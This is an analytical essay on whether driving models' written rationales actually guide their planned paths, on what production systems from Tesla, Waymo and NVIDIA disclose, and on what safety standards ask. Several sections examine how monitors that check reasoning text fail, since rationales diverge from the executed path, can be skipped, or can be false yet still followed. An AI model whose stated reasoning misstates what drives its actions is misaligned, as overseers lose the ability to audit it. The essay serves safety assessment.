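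The test should be closed-loop, with separate results for turns, collisions and leaving the road. It should also include objects absent from the training data. Geiger's talk describes Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes with new obstacles and situations. In tests on these routes, TransFuser++ and other leading planners ignored some new obstacles because they had memorised how to avoid familiar ones. A perception loss could improve the score on familiar routes by strengthening this memorisation.

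Developers should also publish the runs that failed. If a developer tests ten auxiliary tasks that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. KE:SAI's release includes a log of more than 50 experiments, both successful and unsuccessful.

Running the full model with its auxiliary heads switched off shows whether the benefit measured in the ablation depends on those heads running in the deployed car. If the model drives identically with the heads on and off, its advantage over the ablated model came entirely from training.

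## Testing whether a written rationale guides the driving

Vision-language driving models produce a planned path and a rationale, which is a text about the scene and the next manoeuvre, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in front of the van". A rationale is easier to read than a map or a list of boxes. It is evidence about the planner only if the path depends on it, even when it seems to give the reason for the plan.

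### How the text and the path are connected

Developers build these models from language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The camera images and the car's recent motion also become tokens, and each new token can attend to the ones before it. The model can generate the path after the text, before it, or from the same latent features as another readable output.

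AutoVLA generates its waypoints as tokens after the text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also produce the text first, but a second network produces the path. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the language model generates a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes. A smaller network, the action expert, then turns random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which define the path for about the next six seconds.

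The action expert can bypass the rationale even when the text comes first. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert attends to the language model's stored features for the whole sequence, which includes the images, the motion history and the prompt as well as the rationale. It can detect the pedestrian from the image features even if the text doesn't mention her. The rationale's stored features may also carry information that its words do not, because the language model computed them while attending to the images.

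In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that decodes one latent vector into six waypoints and 18 icons, which show, for example, that the car is yielding. They note that the icons reveal what the vector encodes about the scene. As with UniAD's boxes, though, the waypoint network may not use the part of the vector that an icon represents.

Text generated after the model has planned its path cannot affect that path. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) attached a language decoder to frozen UniAD and VAD models. The decoder takes in the models' internal features and the finished path, so its text may describe the path well, but deleting the text would not change the path.

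### Measuring agreement in KITScenes LongTail

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared ten models' rationales with their paths. They used their own dataset, KITScenes LongTail, which has 1,000 nine-second recordings from Germany and focuses on unusual situations such as roadworks, accidents and bad weather. In ordinary driving, a rationale for going straight at a steady speed would match almost any path, so agreement would be little evidence that the rationale guided the driving.

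They split each five-second plan into its first three seconds and its last two, and assign a steering action and an acceleration action to each part. Simple rules derive these four actions from the path. To find them in the rationale, a small language model turns the relevant passage into a vector z. A classifier then chooses the action c whose reference vector μ_c points in the most similar direction:

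ĉ = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

Coherence is the share of the four actions on which the text and the path agree. Suppose the rationale is to brake and steer straight throughout, but in the path the car brakes only in the last two seconds. Three of the four actions match, so coherence is 0.75. A scenario counts as fully coherent only if all four match.

The text and the path disagreed on at least one action in 50 to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner in the comparison, they agreed on all four actions in only 14% of scenarios. Requiring all four to match is a strict criterion. If each action matched independently with a probability of 0.56, Alpamayo 2's average coherence, all four would match in about 10% of scenarios (0.56⁴).

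The measure may also underrate the Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* describes training rationales that contain at most one speed decision and one steering decision, both about the car's first action. Wagner and colleagues used the driving models' usual rationales and did not ask for actions in both parts of the plan, so a short rationale could be right about the first three seconds and leave out the last two. In a separate test, the classifier handled synonyms well, averaging 0.95 out of 1, but it did not have to find actions missing from a sentence.

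### Removing and corrupting the rationale

Disagreement between the rationale and the path suggests that the path does not follow the rationale, but a tester has to change the rationale to find out. Wagner and colleagues first removed it, by hiding it from the action expert in the Alpamayo models and by stopping AutoVLA from generating one.

Each plan received a score from 0 to 10 based on how it compared with several reference paths. A path like the expert driver's could score up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignored the route instruction up to 4, while a crash scored 0.

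| Model | Fully coherent (%) | Planning score | Score without the reasoning | Score when executing the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Removing the reasoning changed the scores very little, and three of the four models improved slightly. The OneVL result concerns latent reasoning. OneVL generates its path from latent features that precede the text, so removing only the text could not have changed the path.

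The researchers then corrupted the rationales of the two Alpamayo models by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a language model choose less likely words, until the text became nonsense. The text's coherence fell much more than the planning score. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the action expert was getting the information it needed from the stored image features.

These experiments show that the average quality of the plans hardly depends on the text, but not how far individual paths moved. Removing a rationale could improve the plan in one scene and worsen it in another, leaving the average unchanged. The score can also miss changes because any path that resembles none of the references gets a default of 3.5, minus any deduction for discomfort. Both Alpamayo models had a median score of 3.5.

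The tests are also open-loop. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop driving scores in CARLA and found a correlation of 0.59, so the score accounts for only about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results (0.59² ≈ 0.35). A rationale that has little effect on one plan could still affect a whole drive, because small differences accumulate.

### Executing the stated actions

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the stated actions were better than the planned path. They passed the four actions to a simple motion model, which converts each into a set amount of steering or acceleration. This improved the average planning score for eight of the ten models. For AutoVLA, the stated actions scored higher than the planned path in 86% of the cases where the two scores differed.

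The Alpamayo models were the exceptions. Executing their stated actions lowered their scores by almost 0.4 points, and those actions won only 46% of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 38% for Alpamayo 2. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models reason well but turn that reasoning into poor paths, while the Alpamayo models reason worse but produce good paths by ignoring their reasoning.

The motion model is partly responsible for the eight improvements. The researchers tuned it on KITScenes training recordings, whereas none of the ten models had trained on that dataset. Six of the eight models that improved were general-purpose or robotics models with no built-in way to produce a driving path. Molmo2-ER gained the most, rising from 2.15 to 3.49, but it often just copied the car's past path. GPT-5.6 Luna's gain, from 4.05 to 4.10, was smaller than its variation between runs. The results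 for AutoVLA and OneVL are more persuasive because both are driving models that improved clearly.

If a motion model receives only the stated actions, the images can affect the path only through those actions. An engineer can test the link from action to motion by entering "brake" and checking that the car brakes. But the reason given for an action still has no effect on the path. The car brakes even if the stated reason is a cyclist and the only person in the road is a pedestrian. The developer would need separate evidence that the reasons are accurate.

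Wagner and colleagues argue that rationales are "a more trustworthy audit surface than commonly assumed" because they often describe better actions than the planned ones. That is a good reason to build systems that execute the stated actions, but a weak reason to audit existing models through their text, since an auditor who reads "slow down for the pedestrian" could approve a path that keeps its speed. For the two best planners, the planned action was also usually better than the stated one.

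A monitor could instead raise an alarm whenever the text and the path disagree. Under the study's strict criterion, Alpamayo 2 would trigger that alarm in 86% of these scenarios, so the monitor would need a narrower rule, such as raising an alarm only when the text describes a stop but the path includes no braking.

### Changing what the rationale means

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far individual paths move. They edited a model's own rationale, kept everything else fixed and generated the path again. Since any new wording might move the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

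Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between corresponding waypoints. The researchers also blanked the camera images to measure how far this moved the path. Finally, they checked whether paths ended on the side (left or right) given in the unedited rationale. The table gives results for recorded real-world driving.

| Model | Text deleted (m) | Decision rewritten (m) | Decision negated (m) | Images blanked (m) | Stated side matches path |
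|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo 1.5's path depends on the meaning of its rationale. Changing the decision in the text moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, but deleting the whole text had barely more effect than a paraphrase. Both results are possible because the action expert can plan from the images when the text is missing and still respond when the text contradicts them. Wagner and colleagues' removal test shows that the planner can work without a rationale, but it can't show that the planner ignores a rationale it is given.

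AutoVLA's text and path usually agree, but the path does not depend much on the text. The path went to the stated side in 89% of cases, yet negating the stated decision moved the path only four centimetres more than paraphrasing the decision did. The text and path probably agree because the model derives both from the same images and route instruction.

For Alpamayo 1.5, the stated side matched the path in only 46% of cases, even though the path responds to the text. The test may understate the agreement because many Alpamayo rationales describe a "nudge" around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its original position in the lane. Such a path can move left as stated and still end slightly to the right.

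Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object named in a rationale. The new rationales no longer mentioned the object, so the text responded to the scene. However, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new rationale.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence from the text. Rationales that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths whenever the model had images or its motion history. The paper reports no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo 1.5, which seems to conflict with the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured. Different scenes and inserted texts may explain some of the difference. An emergency stop from 8 m/s would shorten a six-second path by more than 40 metres, so a change of less than a metre is still far from what a braking instruction requires.

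### False warnings in GridDriver

GridDriver can generate its explanation before or after the path, because Winter and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of examples in each order. To test the explanation-first mode, they inserted short messages into nuScenes frames, with a warning for moving cars and an all-clear for stopped ones, and measured how much the length of the three-second path changed.

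| Inserted message | Actual situation | Change in path length (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning | Pedestrian present | −0.46 |
| Pedestrian warning | No pedestrian | −0.49 |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road free | +0.64 |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road blocked | +0.55 |

The path depends on the text, but it responds almost equally to true and false messages. A false all-clear makes a stopped car plan to move further towards a blocked road. Errors in a rationale can therefore cause driving errors if the planner follows it. An independent reviewer checked 200 nuScenes frames and found GridDriver's explanations fully correct in 80% of them.

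The average effects are small. A pedestrian warning shortened the path by about half a metre, while stopping for the pedestrian in front of the van would shorten it from 24 metres to 10. Adding text also affected the path regardless of what the text meant. Inserting a generic sentence while the car was stopped lengthened the path by 0.96 metres. Winter and colleagues suspect that explanations in the training data often appeared just before a car set off, so the model learned to treat any sentence as a cue to move.

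GridDriver's benchmark runs and its trial on a research vehicle used the other mode, which generates the text after the path. The explanations given to passengers therefore could not have influenced the plans they described, and a safety argument could not cite the text-first experiments in support of those explanations. The vehicle never followed GridDriver's paths, so the trial did not test closed-loop driving, and neither did the experiments.

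### The 2025 evidence of a gap between reasoning and planning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained separate models with different information to test whether the written rationale guides the driving. They prepared about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a set of real recorded drives, and tested the models in simulations where other traffic follows its recorded paths.

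| Information available to the model | Rationale | Closed-loop score at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Images, own motion and route | Yes | 92.4 |
| Images, own motion and route | No | 92.6 |
| Own motion and route only | No | 92.5 |
| Images only | Yes | 79.2 |

Training without rationales made almost no difference, and the same was true of training without images. But an ablation does not show what the model trained with rationales depends on. Song and colleagues therefore also replaced the decision in that model's rationale with an incompatible one from another scene, and the model's score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2.

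They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a leftward drift became a rightward one. In every sample they inspected, the rationale still gave the correct direction for the scene, but the path followed the false history. The model in this test had given the rationale 19% of its final-layer attention while planning. As with UniAD, attention to a piece of information did not mean that it determined the path.

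Song and colleagues propose that rationales are a by-product of training and do not cause the plan. Their evidence is strong for these models on this test, but a model given no images scored 92.5, so the test rarely required knowledge of the street. A rationale about a pedestrian can't improve the score if the model can do as well without seeing her. Wagner and colleagues' unusual scenarios are a better test in this respect, although they lack closed-loop simulation.

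Other studies have found that rationales improve planning. In *Alpamayo-R1*, adding them reduced the path error on difficult drives from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's error over 6.4 seconds fell from 3.76 to 2.95 metres when it generated a rationale first. Both studies compared separately trained models, so, as with detection labels, the benefit may come from training on rationales rather than from generating them at run time.

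### Training for consistency

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a more direct attempt to make the path follow the rationale. During reinforcement learning, the model generates several rationales for each scene, each paired with a path. A program converts each path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour the rationale describes. The consistency reward is 1 if both the speed and the steering match and 0 otherwise. Separate rewards cover the quality of the reasoning and the path. Training makes pairs with above-average rewards more likely. NVIDIA reports that this training raised consistency by 37%.

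A high consistency reward does not show that the path depends on the text, because the reward measures only whether the two match. Suppose the model computes both from the same image features, without using the text to compute the path. If the text is "brake" whenever the model produces a braking path, the reward is always 1, yet a tester could replace "brake" with "keep speed" and get the same path. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the text describe the path more accurately, without making the path depend on the text.

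Even so, this kind of training may have made Alpamayo 1.5's driving depend more on its written rationale. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 and adds reinforcement learning to align the text with the action. The R1 version that Manalu and colleagues tested had no reinforcement learning. Negating the decision moved the path about six times as far in Alpamayo 1.5 as in R1 (0.600 against 0.101 metres). This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one model of each kind. The stated side also matched the path no more often in Alpamayo 1.5 than in R1.

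The training design may explain why dependence rose but agreement did not improve. Reinforcement learning in *Alpamayo-R1* uses paths written as tokens, but the action expert produces the path the car follows. The reward could therefore improve the text's agreement with the token path more than its agreement with the path the car follows.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They call current alignment training necessary but insufficient for the second kind. Their method scored 4% higher on faithfulness than alignment training and 18% higher than training on path error.

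A developer could also train the planner to depend on its rationale by changing the stated decision during training and rewarding the planner when its path changes to match. The developer would then have to make the rationales more accurate, because the planner would respond more strongly to a false statement such as "road ahead is free".

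## What production driving systems expose

Researchers could work out what UniAD's planner receives because its developers published the equations and the code. Companies usually describe the models in their cars in blog posts, product pages and talks, which name the main parts but seldom list each part's inputs.

### Two-stage and single-network systems

A two-stage system has a perception network that passes a description of the street to a planning network. In a single-network system, one model runs from the sensors to the path. If x is the sensor data, y the description and p the path, the two designs are

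two-stage: y = g(x), p = f(y)

single network: p = h(x)

The number of networks in a driving system doesn't determine whether people can read the planner's input. In a two-stage system, the planner's input, y, might include "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, moving left", or it might consist of latent features that only the planning network can use. A jointly trained model can also produce a readable intermediate map, as P3 does.

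Companies use "end-to-end" and "one-stage" loosely. Either term can mean that the planning loss trained every part, that the system is a single network, or that the planner receives no readable description. An assessor should therefore ask what perception passes to the planner, and whether an engineer could write it by hand. The planner's input is readable if the engineer can enter a pedestrian at 14 metres and run the planner on it. If only the perception network can produce a valid input, the planner is using latent features, even if an output head can decode a bounding box from them.

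Product names can be just as unclear. Turing Post uses NVIDIA's name "Halos" for the classical safety stack inside the car, while NVIDIA also uses it for a safety programme covering chips, software and development processes. A certificate that mentions Halos could refer to the stack or to any part of the programme.

### Tesla's auxiliary outputs

Tesla seems to have moved from planning with a readable map to using a single network. In *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, Lan and Hao (2024) inferred from a 2023 workshop talk that the company used occupancy networks for planning, but they called this speculation because Tesla had published no research on its planner.

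Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said at a computer vision workshop that the later design uses one large network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next action (Elluswamy 2025, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). The network no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries, although Tesla can train it to do so as an auxiliary task.

Engineers can still prompt the network for occupancy, objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or ask it in plain language why it made a decision. Elluswamy said these outputs help engineers interpret the model and give "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system". But he said that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary.

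By that description, Tesla's readable outputs resemble PARA-Drive's removable heads. Elluswamy added that these outputs can help the network predict the right controls, but auxiliary supervision alone could explain any such benefit. He described no intervention that would test whether the controls depend on the outputs, and no separate check on the controls.

### Waymo's structured outputs and validation layer

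Waymo has disclosed more about what passes between its components. In the design Waymo described in 2025, one encoder combines camera, laser and radar data and produces objects, semantic information and embeddings (latent features). A vision-language model adds information about rare situations. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when another vehicle is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. The World Decoder uses the outputs of the encoder and the vision-language model to predict what other road users will do, produce maps and generate paths for the car.

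The embeddings could carry information to the decoder that bypasses the objects. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) has the single label "Objects, sensor embeddings", which fits the 2025 description but doesn't show how much the decoder relies on either.

The readable outputs may have more influence after planning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Since Waymo uses its structured outputs for validation on the road, the object list may constrain the car through this layer.

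The validation layer's independence from the planner depends on its inputs. In Waymo's 2025 description, the World Decoder generates both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, errors in the planner's encoder also affect the layer. The layer is also AI-based, so Waymo would need to show how often its learned parts fail.

An assessor should make sure that test results come from the software in the car. Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too large to run on board and uses them to train smaller "student" models. It designs the onboard system to mirror the teacher's structure, but a student can produce the same types of output as its teacher and still detect fewer pedestrians.

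Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the differences between the two companies. It cites EMMA, a Waymo model that maps camera data to paths, objects and road elements. EMMA outputs objects alongside the path, so they are no better evidence that the path depends on them than Tesla's occupancy output is. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), by contrast, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai warns that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models still hallucinate. Both companies' planners can use latent features, so the clearest disclosed difference for a safety argument is the check on the path.

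### NVIDIA's arbitration between two stacks

NVIDIA runs two driving systems in parallel, which it describes as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and an end-to-end stack that runs its Alpamayo model. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry event, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that each stack generates paths and that an arbitration layer evaluates them in real time and selects one.

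Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said the company keeps the classical stack because engineers build it with established methods, which makes it easier to verify. He said of Alpamayo, "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, 2026, *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*).

The end-to-end stack does most of the driving. In RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq says the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the end-to-end stack's. The classical stack's perception therefore matters mainly when the arbitration layer uses it to reject the end-to-end path.

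Whether the layer protects the pedestrian depends on how it compares paths and which system's perception it uses. For example, it could take occupancy from the classical stack and apply the penalties from the earlier three-path example, where the collision penalty is ten times the occupancy probability and the braking penalty is 3.

| Pedestrian's occupancy in the classical stack | Classical path | End-to-end path | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of braking | Selected path |
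|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Brake | Keep speed | 7 | 3 | Brake |
| 0.02 | Keep speed | Brake | 0.2 | 3 | Keep speed |

The layer corrects the end-to-end stack's mistake in the top row, but in the bottom row it discards the right path because it rates braking as needlessly uncomfortable. Always choosing the slower path would prevent that error, but it would also make the car brake for either stack's false detections. The public descriptions of the arbitration layer don't specify which rule NVIDIA uses or where the layer gets its information about objects.

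NVIDIA also cites outside assessments in Kani's article, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. One is by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. Another is the Mercedes-Benz CLA's top score for 2025 in Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-safety rating programme. Euro NCAP tests driver assistance on the whole car as a black box, so its scores don't show which stack produced a good result. As described, neither assessment gives the rate at which the classical stack detects pedestrians that the end-to-end stack misses.

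In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA said its stack has tens of thousands of monitors to detect errors or corruption. It compared the monitors built into its models to error-correcting memory, which catches accidental changes to stored numbers. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for part of a van may have computed every number correctly, so a monitor of that kind might not detect the mistake.

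### When the written rationale is missing

A production model may generate a rationale only some of the time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model that generates reasoning "only when needed" to save computing time. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 metres in that time. Elluswamy likewise said that Tesla's model can reason at length in difficult situations and otherwise output controls directly.

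A monitor that compares the model's reasoning text with its planned path can't work when the model writes none. If the model misses a pedestrian, it may treat the street as routine and skip the reasoning that a monitor could have checked. An assessor therefore needs to know what triggers the text and how often it was absent before a collision or near miss.

NVIDIA uses another model, AlpaJudge, to score reasoning quality and provide training rewards. Its scores could show whether rationales describe the street well, but a good rationale may still have little influence on the path.

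### What other companies have disclosed

Wayve, a British developer, also aims for one large model. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that more data alone won't eliminate hallucinations. He wants an architecture that stays end-to-end but supports a "behavioral safety case", a term that suggests an argument based mainly on how the car drives.

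Earlier Chinese designs had more visible stages. Lan and Hao inferred from a 2023 talk that Momenta's system built a map of the road as the car drove and used it to plan. By September 2026, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, Momenta was developing R7, a world model that learns physical regularities and causal relations from recorded drives. A world model can predict what will happen on the street without producing a map that people can read, so the older description isn't evidence about R7.

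Horizon Robotics' entry in a 2023 planning competition produced a heatmap over space and time, and a separate solver then computed a safe and comfortable path. Lan and Hao think the solver also used occupancy. A competition entry is weak evidence about the company's production software.

In the table, a question mark means that an assessor would have to ask the company.

| Company | Stages | Readable outputs | Stated use on the road | Separate check on the path | Source |
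|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network | Occupancy, objects, signals, road boundaries and text, on request | Interpreting and debugging the model | None described | Elluswamy |
| Waymo | Two encoders and a decoder, with end-to-end training | Objects, semantic attributes, road layout | Validating safety | Onboard layer monitors every path | Waymo |
| NVIDIA | Classical and end-to-end stacks in parallel | Reasoning text when needed; classical perception in an unstated format | Classical stack proposes its own path; use of text ? | Arbitration layer; selection rule ? | 日経ビジネス電子版 Special |
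| Wayve | End-to-end; details ? | ? | ? | ? | Sequoia Capital |
| Momenta, 2026 | R7 world model; stages ? | ? | ? | ? | 日経ビジネス電子版 Special |
| Horizon Robotics, 2023 competition | Network followed by a solver | Heatmap, and probably occupancy | Solver computes the final path | ? | Lan and Hao |
| Mobileye | Separate layers with some end-to-end learning | ? | ? | ? | Mobileye's *Compound AI* |
| Waabi | Modular stack with end-to-end training | Intermediate representations that people can interpret | ? | ? | Self Drive News |

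Separate safety checks seem to be common. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that most developers now combine rules that enforce safety limits with an end-to-end model that judges the situation. Lan and Hao describe an earlier version of this arrangement, Motional's 2022 robotaxi planner, in which an interpretable filter removed unsafe candidate paths before a learned model scored the rest. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) covers CW-Net, the company's later work on real-time explanations.

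### Why companies moved to larger models

Elluswamy gave three reasons for leaving the modular design, although he acknowledged that it was much easier to debug. First, human preferences are hard to write as code. A driver facing a puddle on a two-way street has to weigh driving through it against briefly using the oncoming lane, and no simple rule covers every case. Second, the link between perception and planning can lose important information, especially about uncertainty. Third, a single network takes a predictable amount of time to run, while branching code may not.

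The puddle example is a good argument for learning the planner's preferences, but it doesn't require unreadable input. A learned planner could still weigh a puddle against an empty oncoming lane if it received both in readable form. The argument about lost information applies more directly to readable outputs, and the PARA-Drive experiments support it, since planners did worse with boxes than with queries.

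Waymo favours fewer, larger models because it found that specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, become unmaintainable at scale. With larger models, the training data, rather than engineers' assumptions, can determine what matters. NVIDIA's Xinzhou Wu told Hawkins that end-to-end models also handle speed bumps and lane changes less mechanically.

### What evidence companies lost and what replaced it

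When a company removes the readable boundary, it gives up the component tests and crash diagnosis that a modular stack allows.

Tesla now edits the street scene instead of the planner's input. Its engineers use a neural network to generate video for all eight cameras, and the video responds to the car's actions. In one example, they replayed an old drive in which the car came too close to a pedestrian, and a newer driving model began to move aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. The engineers can also make a vehicle cut across the car's path without changing the rest of the traffic.

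Such a test can show, without using any intermediate output, that the driving depends on the pedestrian. If the car moves aside when she is in the video and doesn't when the engineers remove her, her presence caused the move. The result doesn't show whether the model would react to her in conditions the engineers didn't simulate. The result also depends on how realistic the generated video is. The model might respond to a clearly drawn pedestrian but miss a real one in low sun.

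*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, proposes a partial check on a simulator's realism. Engineers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with the same software and sensor inputs, and treat any difference from the original drive as a measure of the simulator's error. This works best for drives that resemble the recordings, because if engineers add a pedestrian who was never there, they have no original drive to compare with the simulation.

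Waymo also tests its driver in simulation and uses an AI system called the Critic to find bad driving. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model tends to miss people beside vans, the simulator may seldom generate them and the Critic may not flag the resulting near misses. Waymo also uses expert human judgement and data from its driverless fleet, which could expose such gaps.

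Developers also still set targets for perception. In one example from Topan and colleagues, a Level 4 car, which drives itself without human supervision within set conditions, may make one camera error relevant to lane changes every 10,000 hours. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 hours without such an error, or 30 days of driving by 100 cars for ten hours a day.

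Their target for fatal failures is much stricter, at no more than one every 10 million to 100 million hours. If perception errors occur every 10,000 hours, no more than one in a thousand may lead to a death, even at the looser end of that range. The developer would have to show that a separate check or some other protection achieves this reduction. It is also unclear from the example whether the requirement applies to NVIDIA's classical perception or to an output of its end-to-end stack, which the planner might ignore.

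Frequent retraining makes all of this evidence harder to keep current. The Japanese developer Turing, which uses a single model to turn camera images into driving controls, says it develops and tests more than 200 models a month. It could not drive each one for 30,000 hours, so it would need to show which older results still apply.

### What an assessor would need to see

Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, reports that a new part of NVIDIA's programme, Halos Safe, should let regulators trace safety evidence to specific tests. A traceable result is easier to audit, but an assessor would also need documents and access that connect it to the planner:

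1. The software version in the car, with a list of every input to the planner and to any later check. The list should separate readable values from latent features and identify connections that exist only in training.
2. A runnable copy of that version with fixed weights. The assessor must be able to switch off readable outputs, edit a box or an occupied cell, and replay whole drives.
3. The rule for accepting, rejecting or choosing between paths, including its thresholds and what the car does if no path is acceptable.
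4. Logs of every proposed path, its scores and the final choice. Records of rejected paths alone would omit the dangerous paths that the check approved.
5. A list of the sensors, encoders, training data and labels that the planner and the check share, along with counts of how often both missed the same road user.
6. Labelled recordings that the developer didn't use for training or tuning, selected to match where and when the cars will drive.
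7. Comparisons between simulated and real drives, and human reviews of drives that an automated critic passed as well as those it flagged.
8. The full scope of each certificate, including whether the assessor examined a plan, a development process, a component or the finished car.
9. A record of each retraining that shows which tests the developer repeated and which results it carried over.

A company may be unwilling to share its model weights, but an assessor could run the tests on the company's computers. The assessor should choose the drives and the edits, because the company could otherwise select scenes in which the planner happens to follow the readable output.

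## What the safety standards ask of learned intermediate outputs

Three published documents are most relevant to whether an assessor should accept an occupancy map as safety evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for a self-driving vehicle. Developers can use all three alongside ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug.

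ISO and UL sell the full texts of their standards, and the free previews contain little more than scope statements and clause headings. Engineers quote and interpret some of the clauses in their papers, but their interpretations sometimes go beyond the wording.

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition | First, December 2024 | First, June 2022 | Third, March 2023 |
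| Unit | AI system and its parts, such as a trained model | A vehicle function and the electronics behind it | The "item": the vehicle and whatever else its safety depends on |
| Main evidence | Safety requirements on the AI and an argument that it meets them | Triggering conditions and an estimate of the remaining risk | A complete safety case |
| Possible role of a pedestrian occupancy head | A part with its own requirement | A place where a weakness can arise | Support for one claim |

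### ISO/PAS 8800: a requirement on the head

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so the document gives principles for "a project-specific assurance argument". It applies whether the AI performs the driving function or acts as a safety mechanism, so it would cover both a learned planner and a learned check on the planner's path. ISO's catalogue has listed the document as "to be revised" (stage 90.92) since February 2026.

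It is unclear whether an occupancy head is a separate unit. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says that an AI component is either a model, such as a trained network with its weights, or a step that processes data before or after the model. On that reading, an end-to-end driving model is one AI model, and the head is some of its layers. But ISO/PAS 8800 also has an annex titled "Identification of software units within NN-based systems", which suggests that developers may divide a network further. The annex is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements. In the August 2024 draft, ISO also listed "interpretable latent features" among the safety measures for training. Whether a head counts as a unit when the planner can bypass it can't be settled from these headings, and ISO says in the scope statement that the document does not focus on the details of specific methods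 such as deep neural networks.

Suppose the developer does treat the head as a unit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for a requirement. They include the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it will receive, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For the pedestrian in front of the van, an illustrative chain might be:

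- Vehicle: the car does not hit a pedestrian who steps out from beside a parked vehicle, if braking can still prevent it.
- Inputs: city streets by day and under street lighting, on dry or wet roads, with pedestrians up to 40 metres away.
- Occupancy head: within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian becoming visible, the cells she covers read at least 0.5, for all but a stated share of pedestrians.

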